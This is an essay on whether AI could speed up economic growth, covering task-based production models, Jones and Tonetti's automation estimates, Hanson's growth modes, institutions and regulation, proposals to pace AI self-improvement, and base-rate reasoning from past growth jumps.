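Software makes up about 2% of American output, so even unlimited free software would add very little. The one-third row roughly represents AI doing all mental work, assuming that work earns half of all wages and wages are two-thirds of income. Conversable Economist reports a similar gain of 19% from Jones's published essay, but in that case AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives the same 19% when σ is 0.2.

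These gains raise the level of output, so they boost growth only until they have spread through the economy. Automating the last tasks raises output the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one half, output doubles when the share of tasks that can be done for free rises from zero to 50%, and also doubles when that share rises from 90% to 95%.

The same arithmetic helps explain why American income per person has risen less than threefold since the early 1970s, while computing power has risen about 100-million-fold. If computers earn 4% of income and σ is one half, unlimited computing adds only about 4% to output, as long as computers keep doing the same tasks. To get much more output from computers, firms have to use them for tasks that people used to do.

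The numbers in the table are small partly because the calculation keeps everyone in their old job. Suppose eight workers are split evenly between two tasks, each worker produces one unit, and σ is one half. Output is 2. If a machine makes one task free, output rises to 4. If the four displaced workers then move to the other task, output rises to 8. For mental work, with σ at 0.3, the gain would rise from 19% to nearly half if displaced office workers doubled the physical workforce and were just as good at the work, though many of them wouldn't be.

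### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this kind of production function to estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks themselves are complements, with σ = 0.3.

The model requires data on which tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistical agency records that. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several industries and in the private business sector as a whole, then judge how far firms had automated each one. They call this measurement "heroic". By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Yet the people doing the remaining 19% still earned 58% of the income, as one would expect if those tasks were weak links.

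A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, say at $100 a day each, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference in private business is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, the machine would cost about $70 a day after ten years if the worker still cost $100.

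They then imagine that firms had kept buying better machines after 1950 but used them only for tasks machines already did. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, because the better machines would have been working on a fixed set of tasks that became less and less important.

That figure is not very reliable. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1, and rises above 100% if σ is 0.5. An earlier version of the work put automation's share of past growth at "around half", according to Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The weakest part is ChatGPT's estimate of how fast firms automated in the past. If they automated half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving hardly any gain to explain. Jones and Tonetti also have to assume that firms tend to automate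 the tasks where labour costs most. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

### Two scenarios for AI

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which the economy spends part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They assume that ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. They consider one scenario in which AI continues the automation of the past seventy years and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

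| | Past automation continues | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth when the simulation starts | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | growth explodes after 2100 | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

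In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether machines will eventually be able to do everything also makes no visible difference for about 75 years, even though it determines whether the economy is heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts have changed between versions. In January 2026, they forecast output 4% above its old path in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. In the faster scenario, forecast growth in 2040 rose from just under 10% in the March version to 13% in a later one, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). That scenario also begins in 2020 with growth at about twice the actual US rate, so its dates are probably too early even if the mechanism is right.

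What happens in the very long run depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Above one, growth explodes. If Φ is below one and people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth in income per person is

Φn / (1−Φ)

where n is population growth. The slower scenario has Φ at 0.95 and n at 1%, which gives eventual growth of 19% a year. With Φ at 0.90 it would be 9%, and at 1.05 growth would explode. Nobody can measure the inputs precisely enough to choose between these values. The forecasts for the next few decades are less sensitive, because the economy approaches its long-run rate so slowly.

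Jones summed up the results in a May 2026 talk by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". He gave the example of self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than twenty years after one won a desert race in 2005.

### Is information replacing other inputs?

If σ is above one, cheap computing can make up for a shortage of almost anything else, and growth can keep accelerating. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of this in economic data. If information technology were replacing other inputs, firms should spend a growing share of income on it as it gets cheaper. Capital should also earn more relative to labour, and productivity should grow faster. He concluded that the economy was not close to this kind of accelerating growth.

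Newer figures for these indicators are mixed. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American private business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing looks like a complement to other inputs, since firms bought vastly more of it but spent a smaller share of their income on it.

Capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as one would expect from Nordhaus's argument if machines were replacing people. But the share hardly changed between 1950 and 2000, even though, by ChatGPT's count, the proportion of tasks done by machines more than doubled. Automation slowed slightly after 2000, just as capital's share began to rise. Something else, such as higher profits, could have caused the rise.

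Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of AI in the revised American productivity figures released by March 2026, though Syverson doubts that AI started the recent improvement. AI's share of income would be a better test. If that share keeps rising for years while the price of AI falls, the long decline in computers' share will be a poor guide to AI's.

### Sharp and gradual transitions

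Hanson's fitted curves contain an estimate of how earlier growth modes combined. He joined each new mode to the old one with the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the old mode and y the new. This is the production function again, with a in place of (σ−1)/σ. If a is 1, the modes simply add up. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a just above zero makes it very gradual. Hanson found 2.4 for the move from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry.

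He interprets these numbers as evidence of substitution in the first case and complementarity in the second. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced foraging. Better farming released workers for factories, and factories supplied farms with better tools.

"Sharp" here means fast relative to the new mode's doubling time. By Hanson's formula, farming's weight in the world's growth rate rose from 10% to 90% in fewer than three of its doublings, but these took about 2,400 years. For industry, the same change takes about 67 doublings, or about 430 years. If the next mode doubled every 2.3 weeks and combined with the old economy as gradually as industry did, the change would take three years. If it combined as sharply as farming did, the change would take six weeks.

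Hanson uses "complement" more broadly than most growth economists. He applies the word whenever the exponent a is below 1, while they apply it only when σ is below 1, which makes a negative. Industry's exponent of 0.094 corresponds to a σ of about 1.1, which they would classify as weak substitution. If the exponent is positive, however small, the faster-growing mode eventually determines the overall growth rate, whereas the slower one does if the exponent is negative. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 corresponds to an a of −2.3, so if AI's tasks and human tasks combined in that way and the division between them never changed, there would be no transition. In their model, growth speeds up only because machines keep taking over human tasks.

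AI resembles farming when it competes with people for the same work, such as translating a document, and industry when it makes other work more productive, such as by designing a part that machinists then make. For now, making other work more productive seems to matter more for total output, because AI still relies on people for most physical work. General-purpose robots would make competition with people relatively more important.

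Hanson's exponents are too uncertain to settle the matter. He gives no margins of error, and the model with these exponents fits only slightly better than a plain sum of four curves. When he refitted both models to data ending in 1900, the plain sum predicted 35-fold growth in world output over the next century, and the model with the exponents predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Ending the data in 1900 also moved the date at which industry became dominant from 2020 to 2060. His preferred fit, projected forward, implies world growth of nearly 6% in 2026, almost twice the actual rate.

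Another, simpler explanation for the small industrial exponent is that countries industrialized at different times, from Britain in the eighteenth century to much of Asia in the twentieth. World output would have sped up gradually even if each country had industrialized quickly, so the exponent may mainly reflect how industry spread between countries.

### The "horsepower explosion"

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had reviewed the case for explosive growth two years earlier. Besiroglu objected to the phrase "intelligence explosion", used for AI rapidly improving itself. He said it was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines supplied far more power, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved to cities. He expects very capable AI to be one of many changes behind the next acceleration.

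The evidence on steam fits his comparison well. Steam engines added little to British growth before 1830, and a bigger engine was of limited use to a manufacturer who couldn't get goods to market. But AI, unlike a steam engine, can help design a railway or draft a contract. It may therefore produce more of its own complements than steam power did, even if people still have to do physical work such as laying track.

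Erdil added that outsiders underestimate how many different things a job involves. Travel agents, for example, spend only a small part of their time booking flights. Jones makes a similar point about radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Software that reads scans made their other work more valuable, because patients still needed that work.

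Erdil and Besiroglu still expect growth to become explosive once AI can do nearly all work, but they thought this would take a long time. Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by about 2045, and Besiroglu guessed about five years earlier. AI has improved quickly since that interview, so both dates may now look late, but the argument about complements doesn't depend on them.

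### How weak links could give way

Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario depends on two numbers, the elasticity between tasks and the speed of automation. The elasticity has reasonable support. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. But they all describe a time before AI could do much office work.

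The speed of automation is easier to dispute. In private business, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Halving what is left would take about 40 years at that rate, or 17 years at the computer industry's rate of about 4%. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that estimates from the past few decades may not hold once AI changes how research works. For example, AI could help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would slow the rate at which new ideas become harder to find.

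Coey also objects that each new idea in the model improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but inventors can make the most money by working on a bottleneck. When the flying shuttle let eighteenth-century weavers work faster, yarn ran short, and inventors had good reason to build spinning machines. This is a fair criticism, though inventors also chased bottlenecks in the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the historical rate of automation already includes their efforts. The future would differ only if it became easier to aim research at bottlenecks.

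Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, instead of as ordinary capital. That would help most where human labour is the bottleneck and the work isn't physical. He admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them, and he doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be.

Robots could remove many of the other weak links. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any such task that growth requires. It also expects the world economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. In this view, robots' software can already learn well enough and mainly needs more data and computing power, while the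 hardware needs ordinary engineering. The elasticity would then matter much less, because the remaining bottlenecks would be inputs such as energy rather than human labour.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do every task, so the dispute is mostly about when that will be. The evidence for 2030 is thin. It relies heavily on AI's rapid progress at longer software tasks, which may not carry over to physical work, because it costs more for a robot to practise wiring old houses millions of times than for a model to practise writing code that often. Among experts more generally, however, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found more disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

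AI might ease physical bottlenecks before robots are good enough to replace people. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes an "industrial explosion" that begins with AI directing human workers and only later moves on to machines that build more machines. With expert guidance from AI at every step, an inexperienced electrician might do work that now requires years of training. This would make scarce skills more plentiful, but output would still be limited by how much physical work each person can do.

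Firms can also reorganize production so that they need less of whatever is scarce. Self-service shops, for example, let customers fetch goods themselves, which removed most of that task from the shop's payroll without automating it. The list of tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model is fixed, so firms can find better ways to do a task but can't drop it. The model therefore probably overstates how long some weak links will last.

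Reorganization has usually been slow, though. Factory owners had to rebuild around electric motors before they got the full benefit, and American industry didn't finish the change until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee. AI could speed up the planning of such changes, and a new firm can design itself around AI from the start. But it still has to win customers from old firms, put up buildings, and employ someone to sign where the law requires a human signature.

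## Institutions and culture

Many societies had useful inventions and still grew slowly. Some economic historians conclude that technology raises growth only where laws and attitudes allow people to use it, improve it and keep some of the reward. If they are right, AI could overcome every technical obstacle and still add little to growth because courts, regulators, managers or voters limit its use.

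### Secure property and limited government

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest but not the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid nothing for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and didn't repay the lenders until 1628. North and Weingast (1989) use such episodes in *Constitutions and Commitment* to explain what changed with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. A king who can rewrite any agreement can't make a believable promise, and people lend and invest less when they expect to lose their money.

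After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. In return, Parliament voted enough taxes to remove much of the king's temptation to seize wealth, and set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. Parliament could not easily abuse its power as the kings had, because anyone who wanted a favour had to win over both Crown and Parliament, and independent courts could still block it.

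Data on the wider economy were sparse, so North and Weingast looked at government borrowing. The debt rose from about £1 million (2% to 3% of national output) in 1688 to nearly £17 million (about 40%) in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. Borrowing far more usually means paying a higher rate, so the fall suggests that lenders saw less risk.

But interest rates are a rough measure of trust. In March 1694 Parliament approved one loan at 14% and another at 8% under the same constitution. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in a paper also called *Constitutions and commitment*, found that British rates moved together with Dutch ones, which points to causes outside England. In a later version, they add that the extra interest Britain paid for being a risky borrower stayed high after 1688 and even rose. Other critics object that the important reforms came gradually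 before the Revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, answers them by defending a revised version of the theory based on a different set of constitutional reforms.

Even if the Glorious Revolution of 1688 transformed public finance, the money mostly paid for a war with France. Industrial growth took off about seventy years after the Revolution. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, thought economists who linked the Revolution to this growth were "stretching a point". He also thought property was probably secure long before 1688.

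### Evidence from former colonies

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson made a broader case for institutions, by which they mean the rules that decide who can own, trade and govern. Rich countries tend to have secure property, but perhaps only because they can afford good courts. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), they tried to address this problem by using death rates among Europeans in the colonies two centuries ago, which a country's income today can't have caused. Where Europeans could survive, they settled in large numbers and demanded the legal protections they had at home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed too many of them, they set up governments that mainly extracted wealth. Many of those arrangements outlasted colonial rule.

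Across 64 former colonies, those where Europeans had died at higher rates offered weaker protection against the seizure of property in the late twentieth century and were poorer. The estimates imply that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold. But David Albouy later pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned death rates from other countries. Edward Glaeser and colleagues objected that settlers brought their schooling as well as their laws. These findings also address why some countries are richer than others, not why the world economy changed pace.

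*The Rise of Europe* (2005), by the same three economists, describes how growth can help create the institutions that promote it. Atlantic trade enriched merchants in England and the Netherlands, who then had the money and the motive to limit their rulers' power, and those limits encouraged more trade. In Spain, the Crown controlled the trade much more tightly, and no comparable group of merchants grew strong enough to limit the Crown's power.

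### Open debate and respect for commerce

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded half of that year's economics prize to Mokyr for identifying the prerequisites for sustained growth. These include knowing why techniques work and having a society that is open to new ideas and allows change. The other half went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose 1992 model describes creative destruction, in which a better product earns money for its inventor by ruining the firms that sell the old one. Those firms have good reason to resist, so a society needs a way to settle the conflict without letting them block the new product.

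In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr traces this openness to scholars in early modern Europe, who wrote to one another across borders and made their reputations by persuading their peers. Europe had many rulers, so a thinker silenced by one could often publish under another. After the Inquisition forbade Galileo to publish, a Dutch printer brought out his last book in Leiden in 1638.

Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested part of this idea in *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015). They used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work on science and the trades, to measure how many people in each French city followed new knowledge. Cities with more subscribers per head grew no faster than others before about 1750, but faster afterwards. Ordinary literacy didn't predict growth in the same way. The subscriptions date from the late 1770s, so early growth could have created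 some of the subscribers.

Deirdre McCloskey puts more weight on what people thought of business. She argues in *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) that in most times and places the admired careers were in war, government or the church, and people assumed that a merchant was probably a cheat. In Holland and then Britain, writers began to treat trading and inventing as honourable. Talented people then tried them in greater numbers, and their neighbours were more willing to let them succeed. McCloskey rejects North and Weingast's explanation because property had long been reasonably secure in England and many other places.

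Much of her evidence comes from changes in the meanings of words. "Honest", for example, once described a nobleman's honour and came to describe someone who tells the truth and keeps a bargain. Such changes show that attitudes shifted at roughly the right time, but people may also have come to respect merchants because merchants had become rich.

### Places that met some of the conditions

The Dutch Republic is hard to reconcile with any of these explanations. Just before the Glorious Revolution, it was borrowing £5 million at 4%, while the English Crown paid between 6% and 30% for small short-term loans. Merchants had a lot of influence over its government, and its printers published books that other countries banned. Its growth still ended in the eighteenth century, which Mokyr blames on war debts, the trade policies of larger neighbours and domestic groups that used politics to protect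 their incomes.

China under the Song dynasty also grew for a time, and its wealth attracted invaders. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, calls such periods "efflorescences", which never lasted more than a few generations. KUOW's *A Nobel Prize for explaining when technology leads to growth* (2025) notes that many societies before Britain had scientific breakthroughs and better techniques.

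Mokyr argues that better markets and laws mostly help people get more out of the techniques they already have. Once merchants have opened the most profitable routes and land has passed to those who farm it best, there is less left to gain. Good institutions on their own would then raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. They could still be necessary for faster long-run growth, because few people would spend ten years developing an engine if they expected the king to confiscate it.

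Farming may have needed a rule of this kind too. In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (2019), Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argue that the first farmers did not produce more food for their effort than foragers did. On their account, farming made sense only for people who could keep others from harvesting what they had planted, so farming and private property had to develop together. The idea is hard to test because archaeologists can't observe property rights directly. If it is right, both transitions depended on people being able to keep what they had worked for, although a claim to a field is a very different institution from a constitutional monarchy.

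### What AI inherits

AI developers start with most of the institutions that took Europe centuries to build. Investors trust markets enough to fund AI companies on an enormous scale. Anthropic's first sale of shares in November 2026 set a Nasdaq record, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Universities and journals supply trained researchers and published results, and courts enforce contracts and patents. AI companies easily win respect for invention, at least among investors and engineers.

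Patent law may suit AI less well. An American appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, so a company that leaves a discovery entirely to a machine may be unable to patent it. More fundamentally, innovators need time to earn back their costs. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell describes growth models in which each inventor needs a temporary monopoly, through a patent or a trade secret. If improvements arrive too quickly, nobody has a reason to pay for the next one.

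Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model that earns $100 million a month until a rival releases a better one. The company breaks even if it stays ahead for ten months. If faster research lets a rival overtake it in five months, it loses half its money, unless faster research has also halved the cost of building the model. Trammell sees signs of this in the market for language models, where customers quickly switch to whichever is best. He still thinks a shortage of researchers explains more about the pace of growth than a shortage of rewards.

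He also suggests that patents and an entrepreneurial culture gave growth a large boost in the industrial revolution because people could have adopted them much earlier but hadn't. Most countries with advanced AI have already had that boost, so AI can't speed up growth by introducing these institutions, though it may use them better than people have.

### Permission, liability and reorganized firms

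Some of what AI needs to speed up growth does not exist yet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, partly because of regulation and partly because an untested drug can hurt people. They want researchers to ask how testing could become faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

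How much clinical trials slow growth depends on whether they only delay new drugs or also limit their number. If every new drug waits six years but hospitals can test any number at once, ten times as many discoveries still lead to ten times as many drugs, six years later. If hospitals have enough patients and staff for only a fixed number of trials, extra discoveries make the queue longer. Delay does more harm when people need the result of one round of work before they can start the next.

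Safety rules also exist because AI sometimes fails outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. When a patient dies after such a failure, a court has to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company should pay. Until hospitals and insurers know who is liable, they have good reason to keep a doctor in charge of every decision. Clear liability rules could therefore speed up adoption, even if they made developers pay more often.

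Firms also have to change how they divide up work. Trammell gives an example from an OpenAI researcher who had to email him an explanation and then discuss it on a video call. AI could have written the email, but she would have had to study it before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. In a job like this, AI adds nothing until it can do both tasks, and then it may suddenly do the whole job. Slow adoption now is therefore weak evidence that adoption will always be slow.

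### Checking what machines find

New ideas are useful only if people can tell which are right. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, as several checking programs did with Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such a check doesn't show whether a correct result is important, or whether the person submitting it understands it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 in response to AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee lets authors and reviewers use AI, but it limits each author to five submissions, publishes them under the authors' names and asks for a video of an author explaining the work. The conference still received 1,665 submissions,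 about twice as many as earlier editions. Reviewing them all would take about 50,000 hours if three reviewers spent ten hours each on every paper.

Research results are harder to check in fields without proofs. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is evidence that today's agents can't work as independent scientists, but it also shows how much science relies on experts having time to read. If the number of plausible papers grows tenfold and the number of experts doesn't, journals will have to let AI do much of the reviewing or leave most papers unread. AI reviewers could remove this bottleneck if people can tell when to trust them.

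### Whether adoption will stay slow

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organizations change. They oppose what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligent AI will overcome every obstacle. They also criticize people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake, and cite bans on legal advice from AI as one result. Evidence from the past few years mostly supports their view. Most firms that use AI are still trying it out, and few executives report a measurable effect on productivity.

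People who expect explosive growth can reply that it doesn't depend on existing firms adopting AI. A new company can start with AI doing nearly all the work, undercut its rivals and grow without persuading anyone to retrain. This is a better answer to the argument that habits slow adoption than to the argument that laws do. A new law firm staffed entirely by AI has no existing partners to persuade, but it faces the same ban on unlicensed legal advice.

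A more permissive country could also weaken the effect of legal limits on AI. Suppose a country with 1% of the world economy, roughly the Netherlands' share, lets AI do everything and grows at 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%. World growth rises to only about 3.3% in the first year, but after about 20 years the country's economy is as large as the rest of the world's. Other governments would notice long before then, and many would probably relax their own rules to keep up.

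This is close to Mokyr's account of why European rulers couldn't suppress new ideas. Galileo's ideas escaped suppression because printing a banned book took only a press and some paper. An AI economy needs advanced chips, which only a few companies make and governments can refuse to export. It also needs customers, and a drug developed under lax rules in one country still has to satisfy regulators in other countries before it can be sold there. Permissive countries could most easily avoid slow adoption in software and in goods for their own citizens. In heavily regulated trades, adoption is likely to stay slow for longer, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

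### Voters and data centres

Attitudes may matter in the way McCloskey describes, because people who distrust an industry can refuse to let it build. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and went against the data centres in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). They worried about water, electricity, noise and land. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several towns there banned data centres outright, and four others banned any that use more than 25 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest AI sites need. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones.

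The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Developers can still go elsewhere, so the ballots, like the studies of printing and coal in European cities, are better evidence of where growth will happen than of how much there will be. Local bans would slow AI as a whole only if they spread until companies ran short of sites with power, and the Ohio poll suggests that this could happen in some states.

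### A speed limit on self-improvement

AI companies can also slow themselves down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

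Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

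A 14-day wait makes little difference while a new model takes months to build, especially as older models can keep working during the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. He supposes that a runaway process might take six more generations of models, so the waits would add only 12 weeks. But a fixed wait matters more as the cycles get shorter. If each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. In Ord's argument, a minimum cycle time keeps fast progress from becoming infinite, and a fixed wait would set that minimum.

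Anthropic's voluntary wait is a weak commitment because the company can shorten it whenever keeping it becomes expensive. Outside evaluators and a law would make the promise more believable, much as Parliament's control of taxes made the Crown's promises more believable after 1688 in North and Weingast's account. A national law might still not be enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

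### Earlier attempts to slow a technology

Nobody seems to have slowed farming or industry as a whole because they expected it to speed up growth. Foragers could not have known what farming would lead to, and Adam Smith expected growth to stop. People have slowed single technologies, but usually to protect jobs or prevent accidents.

In 1551, England banned gig mills, machines that raised the nap on woollen cloth. Some manufacturers used them anyway, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1809, when the machines had become too valuable to give up. Two years later, textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machinery. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, using the government's power to protect industry at a decisive moment.

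A British law of 1865 limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament didn't raise the limit substantially until 1896. By then, French and German firms led in motor cars, though the law was only one possible reason. Railways, which had their own tracks, kept expanding throughout this period.

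The closest match to Amodei's plan comes from biology. In July 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Genetic engineering later grew into a large industry. But relatively few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and none had billions of dollars of shareholders' money depending on the results.

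## Inference from a few unlike cases

World growth has jumped only twice in the history of the human economy, with farming and with industry. Hanson reaches four cases only by adding the growth of animal brains and the arrival of humans. Critics object that these cases are too few and had different causes. They also object that Hanson picked them because growth rose, so they can't show how often a promising technology raises growth.

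### Two successes in two cases

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a chance from very little evidence. If something has happened in s out of n cases, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every possible value of the chance is equally likely. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so with no cases the rule gives 1/2. Growth jumped in both transitions, so the rule gives a chance of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 3/4, that it will jump in the next.

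The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) reasons in much the same way in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. If growth has jumped twice, he writes, a natural estimate of the chance that it will jump at least once more is above 50%, though the figure depends on one's starting assumptions. Those assumptions matter a lot here because Laplace's two imaginary cases count for as much as the two real ones. A skeptic who started with one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures would get 3/12, or 1/4, from the same history. Two successes also don't rule out a low chance, since an event with a 30% chance will happen twice in a row 9% of the time. Garfinkel's estimate also covers a jump at any future time and from any cause, not just AI.

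In Metaculus' *Phase Transitions and AGI*, Ege Erdil bases a forecast on Hanson's growth modes. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, objects that two transitions don't make a series. He suspects that people call them "phase shifts" to convince themselves that some simple law lies behind them. Erdil replies that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs a model. That is true, but needing a model doesn't make two data points more informative. Commenting on the forecast on the forum LessWrong, one reader calls the historical pattern a relatively weak reason to expect transformative growth within a century. The reader thinks Kremer's model gives a much better one, because it explains how AI could speed up growth by replacing labour.

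### Cases chosen for their outcome

Hanson's list includes an event only if growth jumped, so it can't be used to estimate how often events of this kind speed up growth.

Hanson's own writing suggests that his model leaves out a great deal. He says it in effect treats only a handful of the economy's thousands of large changes as fundamental. He adds that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as the economy's size limits them. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he described "storms" in which a set of tools rapidly improve one another. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, such storms usually end quickly, and no more than three have substantially changed world growth.

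Suppose, then, that the class is ten major technologies: farming, metalworking, the wheel, writing, printing, mechanized industry, the telegraph, electricity, the petrol engine and computers. Growth jumped with two of them, so Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1/4. Other classes give other answers:

| Class that AI joins | Cases | Jumps in growth | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
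| Hanson's four transitions | 4 | 4 | 83% |
| Farming and industry | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Ten major technologies | 10 | 2 | 25% |
| A thousand large changes | 1,000 | 2 | 0.3% |

The last three estimates are based on the same two jumps in the human economy, yet they differ by a factor of 250. Neither end of the table is sensible, because the first two rows rest on the assumption that AI belongs with the successes, which is the point in dispute, and the last rests on the assumption that AI is no more likely to accelerate growth than a new breed of sheep.

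Even the list of ten involves a lot of judgement, because mechanized industry comprises several technologies. If it is split into three entries (the steam engine, the spinning machine and the coke-fired furnace) and only one is counted as causing the jump, the estimate falls to 3/14, or 21%. If none is counted as causing it alone, the estimate falls to 2/14, or 14%.

The list may also understate AI's likely effect on growth. In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, the economic historian Anton Howes agrees with Hanson about small sectors, arguing that even an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Some technologies may therefore have failed to raise growth because they improved a small sector, whereas AI improves mental work, which is a large one.

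But the list leaves out surges of growth that faded. Garfinkel cites a rough estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, while Europe's grew by about half between 1500 and 1700. China may also have made about as much iron in 1000 as Europe did in 1700. On these figures alone, an observer in 1200 had at least as much reason to expect a lasting jump as an observer in 1700. Garfinkel thinks Rome, Han China and the Abbasid caliphate may have had similar surges, which would add several more failures to the record if they count as cases.

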